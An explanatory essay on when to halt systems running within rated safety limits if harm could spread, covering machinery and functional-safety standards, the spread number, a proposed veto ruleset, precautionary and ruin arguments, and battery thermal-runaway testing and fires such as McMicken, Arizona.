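# Halting systems that run within their safety limits when the harm they could do would spread

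## Rated limits, spreading harm and safe states

A battery unit the size of a shipping container is charging from the grid at the power its maker permits. Current, voltage and average temperature are all in range, but one of its several thousand cells has an internal defect and has begun to heat itself. The cell may burn out alone, or it may heat its neighbours until they burn too (engineers call this thermal runaway), and the fire may then reach the next container. The operator can stop charging because a fire could spread, or continue because the unit is within its limits.

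The same choice comes up in power grids, gas fields, stock exchanges and AI testing. Halting is sure to cause some loss, such as unstored power or missed trades, while the harm it prevents might never have happened. Engineers try to settle such choices in advance through ratings and safety standards, so much depends on what a rating covers.

### The vocabulary

Most of the terms come from ISO 12100, the International Organization for Standardization's general standard for machine design, which Malaysia adopted unchanged as Standards Malaysia's *Safety of machinery* (2012). It defines *harm* as "physical injury or damage to health", a *hazard* as a potential source of harm, and *risk* as the combination of the harm's probability and severity. The defective cell is a hazard from the moment it exists, but the size of the risk depends on who is near and what happens next. The standard excludes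 damage to property, domestic animals and the environment. That is too narrow for power cuts and market crashes, so *harm* must also include lost property and lost services.

A *rated limit*, or nominal safety limit, is a value of load, temperature, speed or exposure within which somebody has declared a system fit to run. *Propagation* is the spread of a failure from one unit, person or system to the next. An *isolation zone* is the boundary within which the designers mean a failure to stay, such as the casing of a cell, the steel of a container or the fence of a site. Harm is *confined* if somebody has shown that it stays inside a boundary fixed beforehand, even if the protected unit fails. ISO 12100 uses a similar term, *hazard zone*, for the space in which a machine can expose a person to a hazard, but calling a space a hazard zone does not mean that a failure will stay inside it.

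A *halt* means stopping an operation or refusing to start it, whether a person or a device does so. It should leave the system in a *safe state*, the condition in which it is no longer a danger, which is not always standstill. Opening the main switch stops the battery unit from charging, but if the same switch feeds the coolant pump and the gas sensors, the unit gets hotter and its gas levels go unmonitored. Schneider Electric, a maker of industrial controls, quotes a definition of the safe state from a process-industry standard: "State of the process when safety is achieved". This doesn't tell the designer which state that is for a given system. In ISO's 2010 text, opening the guard of a running machine triggers a stop command, while in *Safety of machinery* (2025), ISO's draft of the next edition, it triggers a command to bring the machine to a safe state.

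An *interlock* is a device or program that makes an action impossible until stated conditions hold. Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Interaction Theory of Hazard-Target System*, give the rule that an underground train's doors should stay closed while it moves. An interlock can enforce that rule by keeping current from the motors until the doors are shut. A *default block* prevents an action unless every condition for it is shown to hold, so it also works when information is missing. If a temperature sensor fails during charging, a simple cut-out that trips at 60 °C lets charging continue because it receives no reading above 60 °C. A default block stops the charging because there is no longer evidence that the cell is cool. An *override* is a deliberate human decision to proceed despite a block.

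### How a rated limit comes about

Suppose, with invented figures, that a maker charges new battery units in a test hall at 25 °C with the cooling on, and finds that they start to overheat at 130 kilowatts. It sets the permitted power at 100 kilowatts, leaving a margin of 30 for ageing, hot days and inaccurate meters. That limit then holds for a sound unit in conditions like those of the test, and for any differences small enough for the margin to cover. ISO 12100 requires designers to record such assumptions at the start as the "limits of the machinery", which cover who will use the machine and how, how much space it needs, how long its parts last, and the temperatures and weather in which it may run.

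The defective cell violates one of those assumptions but doesn't change the rating, so eighty kilowatts may be too much for this unit today even though it is within the rating.

Coupling, or how readily a fire in one container starts a fire in another, depends on the distance between them, the wall between them and the prevailing wind. The 100-kilowatt rating does not account for these factors. The maker set it for a single unit, and somebody else decided how many units to put in a row.

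The requirements in ISO 12100 can cover harm that spreads, though the standard does not name it. The text published by Standards Malaysia requires designers to look for hazards in normal operation as well as in malfunction, and to take account of the highest foreseeable severity even if it is improbable. A fire that spreads to the whole row is foreseeable, so a careful designer would count it. But the examples given for the extent of harm are "one person" and "several persons". The standard also defines *common cause failures* as failures of several items from a single event, and expressly excludes failures that are consequences of each other. Neither the 2010 edition nor the 2025 draft defines a term for failures that propagate from one item to another.

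### Sound parts in an unsafe whole

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) sets out seven lessons from Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety, the branch of engineering that grew up around software-controlled machinery. The first is that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. An unreliable part does no harm if the system around it catches the failure, and reliable parts can cause harm when they interact.

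Dobbe gives the example of software that predicts where crime will occur. Engineers can adjust the model until its output passes a fairness test. But if the police already patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily than others, they will still make more arrests there, and the arrest records then go into training the next model. A check of the software alone would find nothing wrong. Ge and colleagues' list of what can disturb a system covers such cases, with separate entries for component failures and bad interactions between subsystems.

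Leveson defines a hazard as a system state that, together with worst-case surroundings, will lead to a loss. Under ISO's definition the hazard is the defective battery cell, while under Leveson's it is closer to "a cell burning in a container with near neighbours". Leveson's wording gives designers more to work on, because spacing is easier to control than the chemistry of every cell. However, it also leads to disagreement about where the system ends. Dobbe proposes drawing the boundary to include the conditions designers have some control over, and assigning the rest to institutions such as regulators.

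Systems also change after they are tested. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) reviews several theories of how this happens. According to Charles Perrow's normal accident theory (1984), any system whose parts are tightly coupled and interact in complex ways will eventually have an accident that its operators cannot follow as it unfolds. Members of a rival school point to organisations that have run dangerous technology for decades without a major accident. They can fairly reply that an eventual accident matters little if it would take longer to occur than the plant will operate.

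Drift reconciles the two, on the account that Williams and Yampolskiy retell. A good record breeds complacency, and staff find quicker ways of working and gradually depart from the written procedure. Nothing goes wrong until an unusual event requires everyone to coordinate closely again, and they no longer can. ISO 12100 addresses a similar concern on a smaller scale by requiring designers to consider how strong an incentive users will have to defeat a safeguard, for instance because it slows production. At the battery site, drift might mean that somebody parks a spare container in the fire gap, which would not change the rating of any unit.

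### The spread number

The coupling that a rating leaves out can be put as a figure. The *spread number*, R, is the average number of further failures that one failure causes directly; epidemiologists use the same quantity for infections, as the reproduction number. One failure causes R more on average, each of those causes R in turn, which makes R² in the second round, and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total, with the first failure included, is

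1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R).

The expected total is 2 failures at R = 0.5 and 10 at R = 0.9. It rises faster as R approaches 1. Raising R from 0.5 to 0.55 adds about a fifth of a failure, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 adds ten. At R = 1 or above, the sum has no finite value, and only the size of the system limits the expected total.

Two hypothetical sites each have 200 identical battery units, all charging at the same permitted power. At the first, which has wide gaps and fire walls, a burning unit ignites 0.1 others on average, and a fire destroys about 1.1 units. At the second, where the units are close together, a burning unit ignites 1.2 others on average, and a fire can destroy most of the site. An inspector who checked only whether the load was within the rating would find no difference between the two sites.

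If the number of further fires each fire ignites varies by chance around its mean (a Poisson distribution), then at R = 0.9 about two first fires in five ignite nothing else, and the mean of ten comes from a few very long chains. Even at R = 1.2, roughly 69% of first fires die out early. An operator of the crowded site who has seen two fires go out by themselves has therefore learned little, since that would happen nearly half the time. ISO 12100 similarly warns against presuming that the risk is low because the accident history is short or mild.

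The formula is a simplification because it treats every failure as equally likely to cause others. In a real row of containers, the dwindling number of untouched neighbours slows the spread, while the build-up of heat speeds it. In a power grid, the remaining lines take over the load of those that have failed, so R can rise during the event. Like a rating, a measured R is reliable only under the conditions in which it was measured.

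### When harm is not confined

People who say that a harm "cannot be confined" may mean any of three things, and a halt does a different job in each.

Harm may cross a physical boundary, as when a fire spreads to the next container or toxic smoke drifts over the fence into a housing estate. Distance and walls are the natural remedies, and halting the system helps only if it happens before the harm crosses.

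The harm may continue after the system stops. Once a battery cell has begun to heat itself, switching off the charger doesn't stop the reaction. Machines can pose a milder form of this problem. A heavy blade takes time to stop spinning, so ISO 12100 describes guards that stay locked after the stop command until the danger has passed. Where harm outlasts the stop, the halt has to come early, and the safe state may require some equipment, such as the coolant pump, to keep running.

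Sometimes nobody can show how far the harm would spread, perhaps because the cells are of a new type that no laboratory has burned at full scale. The harm might turn out to be small, but no instrument reading will settle the question, which makes this the hardest case for anyone who has to decide on a halt. Someone has to run the test, accept the uncertainty or keep the unit switched off. Blocking the unit by default puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to start it.

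### What the standards put first

ISO 12100 sets out a three-step method for dealing with a hazard. The designer first tries to remove or reduce the hazard through the design itself, then adds guards and protective devices against whatever remains, and finally provides warnings and instructions for what is left after that. Design comes first because features built into a machine tend to keep working, whereas guards can fail, users can defeat them, and people do not always follow instructions. For the battery site, a less flammable chemistry or wider spacing belongs to the first step, an automatic stop to the second, and a sign for the fire brigade to the third. A cut-out that enforces a rated limit is also a second-step measure, so the method ranks it below removing the hazard by design.

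The current revision keeps this order and adds artificial intelligence to the scope, but the text is not final. According to IBF Solutions, a consultancy, the 2025 draft failed its vote at the end of that year and a third draft followed on 1 August 2026.

IEC 61508 is the International Electrotechnical Commission's corresponding standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems. It deals with functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a device doing the right thing at the right time. *Functional safety and IEC 61508* (2004), an introductory guide, calls functional safety "just one method of dealing with hazards" and puts safe design before it. The standard requires designers to consider removing the hazard at source but gives no detailed guidance on how, as Omron's *Does IEC 61508 Cover The Elimination Of Hazards At Source?* points out.

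ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, covers cases where a system works as designed but the design is insufficient for the situation. One example, which Dobbe recounts, is a 2016 crash in Florida in which a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a lorry crossing the highway. American accident investigators found that the system "was not designed to, and could not, identify the truck". The remedies under ISO 21448 are to improve the function or restrict the conditions of its use, and part of the work is searching for dangerous situations that nobody has yet thought of.

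When the remedy is a protective stop, IEC 61508 grades the stop by *safety integrity level*, from 1 to 4. Each level covers a range of probabilities that the stop will fail to act. The software company itemis gives the ranges as follows.

| Level | Stop needed only rarely: average probability that it fails when needed | Stop in frequent or constant use: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
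| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (IEC 61508, 2010) does not allow designers to claim a failure figure below the level 4 range for a single safety system. These figures apply to random hardware failures. IEC concedes that nobody can in general put a probability on a mistake in the specification, and the standard relies on prescribed working methods to prevent such mistakes. If the specification calls for a stop when the *average* temperature reaches 60 °C, one hot cell among thousands may never trigger it, even though the safety system meets its rated level. The level also does not show that the stopped state is safe. Under the IEC 61508 definitions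 that Schneider Electric quotes, a fault that triggers an unnecessary stop counts as a "safe failure", which is reasonable for a saw but much less so for a hospital's power supply.

The level affects how often a first fire starts, while the spread number R affects how many units burn as a result. Suppose that only a protective stop can keep a defective cell from setting its container on fire. Raising the stop by one level makes first fires about ten times rarer. Crowding the site so that R rises from 0 to 0.9 makes each first fire about ten times larger, which cancels the gain. At the site where R is 1.2, a better stop still makes a first fire rarer, but it doesn't reduce the number of units that can burn once a fire has started.

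## A proposed rule that forbids any release that cannot be confined

Under IEC 61508, even the best protective stop is expected to fail occasionally when it is needed. A stricter view is that nobody should run a system whose failure might spread. Liu (2026) sets out this view as a technical specification in *The World Reliability Ruleset (WRS)*. The ruleset applies to any use of force and to any action whose failure could cause irreversible physical damage, a cascading collapse or deaths. It has seven core clauses that apply everywhere and five sets of further rules, for energy, motion, grids, life support and armed force.

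### Rule WRSE-02

The second energy rule, WRSE-02, concerns damage that cascades across several units. Its two triggers are that released energy may pass the physical boundary of a single controlled unit and that its reach "cannot be strictly confined to a predefined isolation zone". The operator must then block the action even if it stays within "nominal design parameters", and may not cite system-wide benefit or localised sacrifice as a reason to continue.

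Suppose a battery container rated for 100 kilowatts is charging at 80, and another container is close enough to catch fire. WRSE-02 requires the operator to stop charging, even though the load is within the rating, the town needs the power this evening, and only one row would burn.

Liu leaves some important terms undefined. A "single controlled unit" could be a cell, a container or a whole site. If it is a cell, the first trigger applies all the time, because a warm cell heats its neighbours in ordinary use.

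The two triggers are also not joined by "and" or "or", so it is unclear whether the rule requires both or only one. Suppose an operator draws the isolation zone along the site fence and can show that a fire would stay inside it even if all 200 containers burned. The second trigger is then absent, but the first is present because a second container may catch fire. If the rule requires both, charging may continue even though one fire could destroy the site, whereas if either is enough, charging must stop. The "either" reading fits the rest of the ruleset better, since Liu treats a single violation as enough for a veto and any ambiguity as a reason to block.

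### The core clauses

The first core clause is a default block that covers every applicable constraint:

permitted = c₁ AND c₂ AND … AND cₙ

Each c is either true or false, and a missing value counts as false. The rule does not combine the constraints into a score, so meeting some of them cannot make up for failing another.

*LERA* (2026), a related paper by Liu on human judgment in automated systems, describes modern systems as "Default-Execute", meaning that they act unless something interrupts them. That is too sweeping, since interlocks on trains and machines already block action by default. Liu compares the missing safeguard to a circuit breaker, which must be closed before current can flow. But a household breaker normally stays closed and opens only on a fault, which is the arrangement Liu wants to replace. A contactor is a better comparison because it stays closed only while a control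 current powers its coil.

Under another clause, once an action reaches a boundary set by the ruleset, no numerical value or tolerance margin can make it legitimate. An operator therefore can't escape a block by raising the temperature that triggers the alarm. However, people also need numbers to show that a fire will not spread, such as the distance between containers or the temperature of the neighbouring wall. The companion paper, *Establishing Structural Execution Boundaries for Irreversible AI Actions* (Liu, 2026), even suggests a numerical veto when temperature differences between cells exceed safety parameters. The two texts agree only if numbers can be used to impose a block but never to lift one, which would rule out the main use of a fire test.

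The operator is also bound by the clause "Low probability does not reduce prohibition." WRSE-02 does not list this clause as part of its basis, but every domain rule inherits all seven clauses.

The clause against automatic continuation adds the most to an ordinary rating. An approval lapses whenever the system's state, operating mode or surroundings change, and the action stays blocked until a new evaluation is complete. If the sensors can't show whether anything has changed, the system must assume that it has. This would catch gradual changes, such as someone parking a spare container in the fire gap. But Liu sets no minimum size for a change that counts, so approvals could lapse constantly as a battery warms during charging or the weather changes through the day.

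Under the remaining clauses, neither urgency nor expected benefit justifies going ahead, an identifiable person must accept responsibility for the action, and official authorisation cannot lift a block.

Liu's worked example for energy illustrates a neighbouring rule, WRSE-01. In it, temperature monitors in a storage system fail intermittently during high-power charging. The power is within rated limits and the system has a long record of stability, but it must stop because nobody can reliably observe where the energy is going. That requirement is hard to object to. Liu gives no worked example for WRSE-02, where the sensors may all be working and the only problem is how close the next unit is.

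### Who stands behind the ruleset

Liu signs as an independent researcher and gives an email address at Winston Battery, a battery company. According to LERA Institute's *Founder & Statement*, she founded the institute and worked in energy systems through Winston Battery for more than a decade. The company publishes the ruleset on its download page, beside guides to charging and battery selection. Her connection to the company gives her relevant experience and possibly a commercial interest in which batteries count as safe.

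The text uses the "must" and "shall" of an official standard, but Liu presents it as a conceptual framework, claims no regulatory authority, and warns against using it in place of engineering design or risk assessment. In the Chinese edition of *World Reliability Ruleset*, Liu (2026) says the document is a way to secure copyright in the text and is not a guide to engineering. The *Disclaimer* from her LERA Institute rules out any guarantee of safety, and the institute's *Standards Initiative* puts shared definitions first on its roadmap and possible review programmes last.

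A web search for the ruleset by name finds only pages by Liu, her institute and the company. LERA Institute's *Media / Press* page lists no outside coverage and no users. Nobody independent appears to have adopted, tested or criticised the ruleset, although Liu invites all three and calls the first version a baseline for empirical testing. So there is no evidence that the rules work in practice. They are worth examining because Liu states the strict answer with so few qualifications that its consequences are easy to trace.

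### What "may" covers

If "may" covers any possibility, the rule forbids nearly every large battery. At the well-spaced site described earlier, roughly one in ten initial fires spreads to another container. The rule would block that site even if only one in ten million did.

No amount of testing could lift such a block, because tests cannot show that the probability of spread is zero. If a laboratory set fire to 300 containers, one after another, and no fire spread, it could rule out only a probability above about 1%, with the usual 95% confidence. After 3,000 burns without spread, the limit would be about 0.1%. Liu's energy rules also cover compressed, chemical and mechanical energy, so testing could not lift a block on gas tanks or dams either.

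The strict reading of WRSE-02 can also forbid the remedy for a defective cell. Stopping the charger leaves the stored energy in the battery, so an operator who suspects a defect may want to drain the unit. But draining also releases energy, and if it could overheat the cell and start a fire that spreads, the rule forbids draining as well as charging.

A milder reading accepts a tested barrier as confinement. It draws on a passage about "execution maturity", in which Liu lists the evidence a system should provide before anyone lets it act irreversibly:

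- Its physical outputs stay within bounds declared in advance, for stated operating conditions.
- Outsiders can check the measurements and thresholds independently.
- Records link every action to a responsible person.
- The system falls back to a blocked state when it loses its sensors or its integrity.

A maker that burned one container under outside supervision, and showed that the one next to it did not ignite, could offer the result as evidence of the first kind. The maker would need new evidence after a major change to the software, the sensors or the surroundings. This is close to existing practice, since battery makers already test whether fire spreads from cell to cell. The ruleset would add a firm rule that benefits cannot substitute for a barrier, and that a barrier in unknown condition counts as no barrier.

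The milder reading is much easier to defend, but it has weaker support in the text. Liu labels the maturity passage "informative", and whether a system conforms depends only on the core clauses and the domain rules, including the "may" in WRSE-02.

### The emergency override

Liu writes in section 2.2 that "no exception mechanism exists within WRS". Section 2.8 then sets out an Emergency Override Protocol for rare, catastrophic conditions in which a human authority decides that irreversible action is necessary to prevent "a larger imminent harm".

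Only an identified person can start the override, and the system must verify that person's identity in a way that nobody can later deny. The system then enters a mode labelled as outside the ruleset, and full responsibility passes to that person. An unalterable record must show the time, the person's identity, a reason code, and the override's scope and duration. When the override expires, the default block returns. The log must mark everything done during the override as "override-executed", and nobody may later present it as permitted by the ruleset.

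Liu denies that this is an exception and calls it a "governance mode switch". The distinction is somewhat useful, because an automated system can't grant itself an override and a manager can't claim later that the safety rules allowed the action. But a container that charges under an override can still burn like any other. Deciding whether the override applies also requires comparing one harm with another, which WRSE-02 excludes. So Liu keeps the trade-off but moves it from the machine to a person who has to sign for it.

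Other passages make it unclear when the override is available. In the companion paper, Liu writes that authority cannot override any constraint, and one of the life-support rules specifically bars emergency authorisation from lifting a block. A hospital engineer who read all of this would not know whether section 2.8 applied.

The safeguards are also weak. One person can start an override, and a two-person key is only an optional design feature. The binding text requires a reason code but no evidence that the larger harm is real, and it doesn't limit renewals, so a site manager could override the block every evening while keeping complete records.

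### The ruin argument

The best case for an absolute rule is that the risk is repeated. In the companion paper, Liu argues that rare failures add up over many runs into "eventual certainties", while risk thresholds treat each run separately. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) had already made a fuller argument in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, based on what they call ruin, the total failure of a system. They hold that nobody should take an action suspected of risking severe harm to general health or the global environment unless its safety is nearly certain, and that the burden of proof falls on whoever proposes it.

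If each run independently carries a chance p of ruin, the chance of at least one ruin in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1 in 10,000, the results are as follows.

| Runs | Chance of at least one ruin |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 50,000 | 99.3% |

A site that charges 200 containers once a day completes 10,000 runs in fifty days.

An ordinary comparison of costs and benefits can miss the difference between a loss the owner can recover from and one that ends the business. Suppose, with invented figures, that each run earns €100 and carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a €500,000 loss. The average loss per run is €50, so an owner who can afford to rebuild should carry on. If the loss would instead end the business for good, the owner can expect about 10,000 runs before that happens, earning about €1 million in total, however many runs were planned. *Precautionary Principle*,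 a summary from the New England Complex Systems Institute, where two of the co-authors worked, goes further and treats ruin as a possibly infinite cost that no benefit can outweigh. An infinite cost settles the comparison in advance, so the dispute is over which losses should count as infinite.

Repetition alone doesn't justify a ban. A regulator who will accept a 1% chance of failure over 10,000 runs can require a chance of no more than about one in a million per run. IEC 61508 similarly limits dangerous failures per hour. A ban is justified only if the loss would be so total that no lifetime probability of it is tolerable. Multiplying a small probability by an irreversible outcome yields a small probability of a permanent state change, not "a permanent state change" itself, as Liu claims in arguing for a ban.

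The ruin argument does not apply to most battery fires. A table in *The Precautionary Principle* assigns localised, recoverable harm to ordinary risk management and reserves "avoid at all costs" for systemic, irreversible harm. Containers in a row are interconnected, which is a feature of the second group, but a fire among them is local and the owner can replace the equipment. The fire may also kill somebody, which is irreversible, but so may a fire confined to one container. Liu's veto covers all these cases because her ruleset applies to any irreversible physical consequence, however limited.

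### When the halt is also dangerous

The best-known objection to strict precaution comes from the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) argues against the strong form of the principle, which puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity, as in the Wingspread Declaration of 1998. Every option, including inaction, creates some risk to health or the environment, so a rule against creating such risks forbids every option and, in Sunstein's words, "leads in no direction at all". Sunstein does not dispute that regulators may act on a small or unproven risk.

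Halting the battery site might mean running diesel generators or leaving a clinic without power in a heatwave, and some real halts have done measurable harm. Sunstein thinks people overlook such harms for several reasons. One is *probability neglect*, which is focusing on how bad an outcome is and forgetting how likely it is. Another is *system neglect*, which is missing how a precaution affects everything around the hazard. Liu's clause on low probability would turn probability neglect into policy, and the ban on citing system-wide benefit would do the same with system neglect.

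Liu acknowledges that her framework does not guarantee that a system will be available. She describes a permanently blocked system as a governance choice that puts avoiding irreversible harm ahead of keeping things running. This position is coherent if halting only makes the system unavailable, but halting often has other effects. In Liu's grid example, an operator must not switch a network node at peak load because the switching might start a cascade. If the operator meant to relieve an overloaded line, the block leaves that line overloaded. The grid rules also seem to obstruct load shedding, in which operators deliberately cut off some customers to save the rest of the network.

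The same difficulty arises in medicine, where one of the life-support rules blocks an intervention that is itself a source of irreversible harm. Read literally, that rule would block much emergency surgery. In an example about unreliable patient data, Liu sensibly keeps basic life support running, but her examples are not binding.

### Which harms justify a veto

Taleb and his co-authors answer the charge of paralysis by restricting the principle to ruin. LSE's *Risky Business*, a commentary on their paper, explains that precaution should settle a question only when the potential harm is systemic and could end in total, irreversible ruin, so an evening without power does not qualify. If running the system could bring ruin and halting it could not, the principle favours halting it, and Sunstein's contradiction does not arise.

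Sunstein accepts much of this. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, he proposes that regulators who don't know the size or likelihood of an irreversible harm should buy an "option", paying now to keep the ability to prevent it later. A temporary halt can work this way. An operator with a new type of cell might lose three months' income while a laboratory burns a full-size unit, but could still start up afterwards. In *Laws of Fear*, he also sees merit in *maximin* (choosing the course whose worst outcome is least bad) when the possible outcomes are extremely bad and nobody can assign probabilities to them. But he warns that sometimes every choice risks irreversible harm. If both running and halting could be ruinous, the veto again gives no way to choose between them.

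What counts as ruin is also open to dispute. The NESS (2014), a sceptics' blog, accepted essentially zero tolerance for risks to human civilisation, but rejected counting any permanent harm as infinite and asked whether that would include very small harms. Taleb also requires that the harm spread through the whole system, so the answer depends on how large the system is. The crowded battery site has 200 containers, while a new infectious disease could reach most of humanity.

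WRSE-02 would impose the same veto in both cases. The ruin argument supports the veto for the disease but not for the battery site, where the harm can spread a long way and still stop. The defensible part of the rule at the battery site is its burden of proof, which requires the operator to show where a failure would stop. The operator should wait for that evidence if waiting is itself safe. For batteries, the evidence comes from setting one unit on fire and seeing whether the neighbouring units ignite.

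## Battery fires that pass from cell to cell

The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) writes fire standards that many American authorities adopt. The 2026 edition of NFPA 855, its standard for battery storage, was the first to require makers to set a whole battery unit on fire and show that the next one does not catch. Before that, laboratories started with a single cell and could often stop testing well before they reached a whole unit. Fires in Arizona, South Korea and California had already spread much further than one cell by the time the 2026 edition came out.

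### From a defect to a burning neighbour

A lithium-ion cell has two electrodes in a flammable liquid, with a thin plastic film called the separator between them. If a metal particle or a growth of lithium pierces the separator, current flows through the hole and heats that spot. The heat sets off chemical reactions that release more heat. Thermal runaway starts when the cell makes heat faster than its surroundings can carry it away, according to the *Moss Landing BESS Fire Report* (2025) from WECC, the body that oversees grid reliability in western North America.

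The hot cell then gives off flammable and toxic gases, and the rising pressure forces them out through a vent. The gases may ignite at once, or collect in the container and explode later. Meanwhile, flames and direct contact heat the neighbouring cells, which go through the same sequence.

How violently a cell fails depends on its chemistry. According to WECC, nickel manganese cobalt (NMC) cells become unstable at about 160 °C, burn at up to 800 °C, and eject gas, liquid and burning solids for 10 to 30 seconds. Lithium iron phosphate (LFP) cells become unstable at about 230 °C, reach about 620 °C, and emit mostly smoke and gas. Makers are moving to LFP for new storage sites, partly because it is cheaper.

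Every large battery has a battery management system, the electronics that track voltage, current, temperature and charge. It can stop charging when a reading nears a dangerous value, but an internal defect may barely affect the readings at first. The current through a small internal short doesn't pass through the meter at the terminals. Cells wired in parallel hold up the voltage of a defective one, and a temperature sensor a few cells away is slow to warm. At Moss Landing in California, the first sign of thermal runaway was a fire alarm in the building.

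Disconnecting the unit doesn't stop the reaction, because the energy driving it is already inside the cell. An NMC cell in thermal runaway also supplies its own oxygen, so smothering the fire may put out the flames but leave the cell heating its neighbours.

### Heat passed on against heat needed

WECC's temperatures allow a rough estimate of whether one cell can set off the next. Suppose two identical one-kilogram NMC cells are at 800 °C and 30 °C. Warming either cell by one degree takes roughly 1 kilojoule, so the cool cell needs about 130 kilojoules to reach 160 °C, and the hot cell releases about 640 kilojoules as it cools to the same temperature. The hot cell therefore has to pass on only about a fifth of that heat to set off its neighbour, and this fraction is the same for identical cells of any mass.

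LFP has a much smaller surplus. The neighbour needs 200C, and the hot cell releases 390C as it cools to 230 °C. That is enough heat for one neighbour but slightly too little for two.

A barrier between the cells leaves the amount of heat unchanged but slows its passage, so that the cooling system has time to remove it. If k is the heat that crosses between the cells each second per degree of difference, and h is the heat each cell loses to the coolant each second per degree above 30 °C, the neighbour's temperature T₂ follows

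C × dT₂/dt = k(T₁ − T₂) − h(T₂ − 30).

The first term on the right is heat arriving from the hot cell at temperature T₁, and the second is heat lost to the coolant. The hot cell follows the same equation with T₁ and T₂ exchanged. The table uses WECC's NMC temperatures and assumed round values for the rest. The barrier is a 2-millimetre sheet of good insulation between faces of 150 square centimetres. The peaks leave out heat the neighbour generates, so a peak above 160 °C means the neighbour goes into runaway.

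| Arrangement | k (watts per degree) | h (watts per degree) | Neighbour's peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| No barrier, cooling on | 15 | 0.6 | 379 °C |
| Barrier, cooling on | 0.3 | 0.6 | 126 °C |
| Barrier, cooling at a quarter | 0.3 | 0.15 | 236 °C |

With these temperatures, the neighbour survives only if k is below about 0.8 times h. The barrier therefore works only while the cooling does, so an emergency stop has to leave the coolant pump running. The calculation leaves out flames and jets of hot gas, which can go round a barrier, and assumes that only one cell is hot at the start. If a leak sets off several cells at once, the cells between them receive heat from both sides.

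### Tests of spread

Limits on a cell's voltage, current and temperature are meant to keep it from failing. UL 9540A, a test method that Underwriters Laboratories (UL) first published in November 2017, covers what happens if a cell fails anyway. The laboratory forces cells into thermal runaway and measures how far the failure spreads. *Large-Scale Fire Testing of Battery Energy Storage Systems* (2026), a paper from WECC and the American Clean Power Association, the industry's trade body, describes four levels of the test.

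| Level | What the laboratory examines | Editions 1 to 5 | Edition 6 (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell | Whether the cell can go into runaway, and what gas it gives off | Starting point | Required |
| Module, a case of cells | Spread from cell to cell | If the cell results called for it | Required |
| Unit, usually a rack | Spread from module to module | If the module results called for it | Mainly for home batteries |
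| Installation | Spread between units, and fire protection | If the unit results called for it | Required for most lithium-ion systems, with a pass or fail |

In the first five editions, a product that contained the failure at one level could skip the next. Schraiber and Schwalb write for UL in *Understanding UL 9540A, NFPA 855 and Large-Scale Fire Testing* that this encouraged sturdier designs, since makers built their racks to pass at the unit level. But skipping levels also meant that many systems never burned as complete units, so engineers had to calculate how a large site would behave, according to Anthrathodiyil (2026) in *NFPA 855*, a fire engineer's guide to the new edition.

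The American Clean Power Association cites a 2024 review by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which found that most failures with a known cause began outside the cells and modules. Rainwater or leaking coolant, for instance, can cause electrical arcs across many cells at once, and a module that can contain a fire in one cell may not contain a fire in twenty. This weakens the case for stopping early, which depends on fires beginning with one bad cell. According to the association, fires in products with good UL 9540A results were the main reason for the new test.

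That test covers the worst case within one unit. Laboratories set the whole unit alight and let it burn with the fire suppression switched off, according to Energy-Storage.news' *National Fire Protection Association releases NFPA 855 ESS safety standard, 2026 edition* (2025). They place other enclosures around it at the smallest spacing the manufacturer recommends, with sensors to detect overheating. The fire may consume the first unit completely, but it must not set off thermal runaway in the next.

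NFPA's new edition required such a test but did not at first specify how to run it. CSA Group, a Canadian standards body, warned of confusion and inconsistent results and proposed an amendment recommending the procedure in its own standard, C800 (NFPA, 2025). Although CSA Group was promoting its own product, the edition did lack a procedure. UL's sixth edition, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has a thirty-page procedure, compared with two pages in C800. For indoor systems, it also covers how well the building's sprinklers work.

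A good result also has commercial value. The proposal explains that test data can justify storing more energy in one place or putting units closer together. Since the data can be used to shrink the gap that keeps a fire from spreading, it matters that the test used the same gap as the site.

China has tightened its rules for vehicle batteries in a similar way. The 2020 edition of GB 38031, its mandatory safety standard, allowed a battery pack to burn after one cell failed, provided the car warned its occupants at least five minutes beforehand. GB 38031-2025, which has applied to new vehicle types since July 2026, keeps the warning but also requires that the pack not catch fire or explode. The isolation zone is now the pack itself. In the American test for storage sites, it is the whole enclosure, which makes sense where no one sits above the batteries.

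### McMicken, Arizona, 2019

The McMicken battery was a single container in Surprise, Arizona, owned by the utility Arizona Public Service (APS). On 19 April 2019 a cell in one rack went into runaway. The fire suppression system released its gas as designed, according to WECC, but the gas could not stop heat from spreading to adjacent cells. Flammable gas built up in the closed container for about three hours and exploded after firefighters opened the door. The explosion put eight firefighters and a police officer in hospital, according to pv magazine's *New reports look at 2019 Arizona battery explosion*.

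Nobody had been running the battery beyond its limits in any obvious way. An executive at Fluence, which had supplied it, said in Greentech Media's *The Arizona Battery Explosion Is Changing Conventional Wisdom on Safety* that things had largely worked as intended and "we still had an event". According to *Battery Energy Storage System Cascading Thermal Runaway* (2021), a note from NERC, the North American grid reliability body, the designers had not addressed the risks because few people understood them when the battery went into service.

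The consultancy DNV GL, which investigated the fire for APS, traced it to a defect inside one cell, where lithium metal had probably grown through the separator. LG Chem, which made the cells, rejected this and attributed the fire to heat from outside the cell, such as an electrical arc. Each account suited the party that had paid for it, and the fire had destroyed much of the evidence.

The dispute matters for liability and for quality control at the cell factory, but much less for the decision to halt, because under either account the heat passed between cells that had no barriers and the gas had no way out. NERC reports that the runaway badly damaged every module in the rack but left the nearby racks mostly intact. That result might have passed a rack-level test that measured only the spread of heat, even though nine people were hurt.

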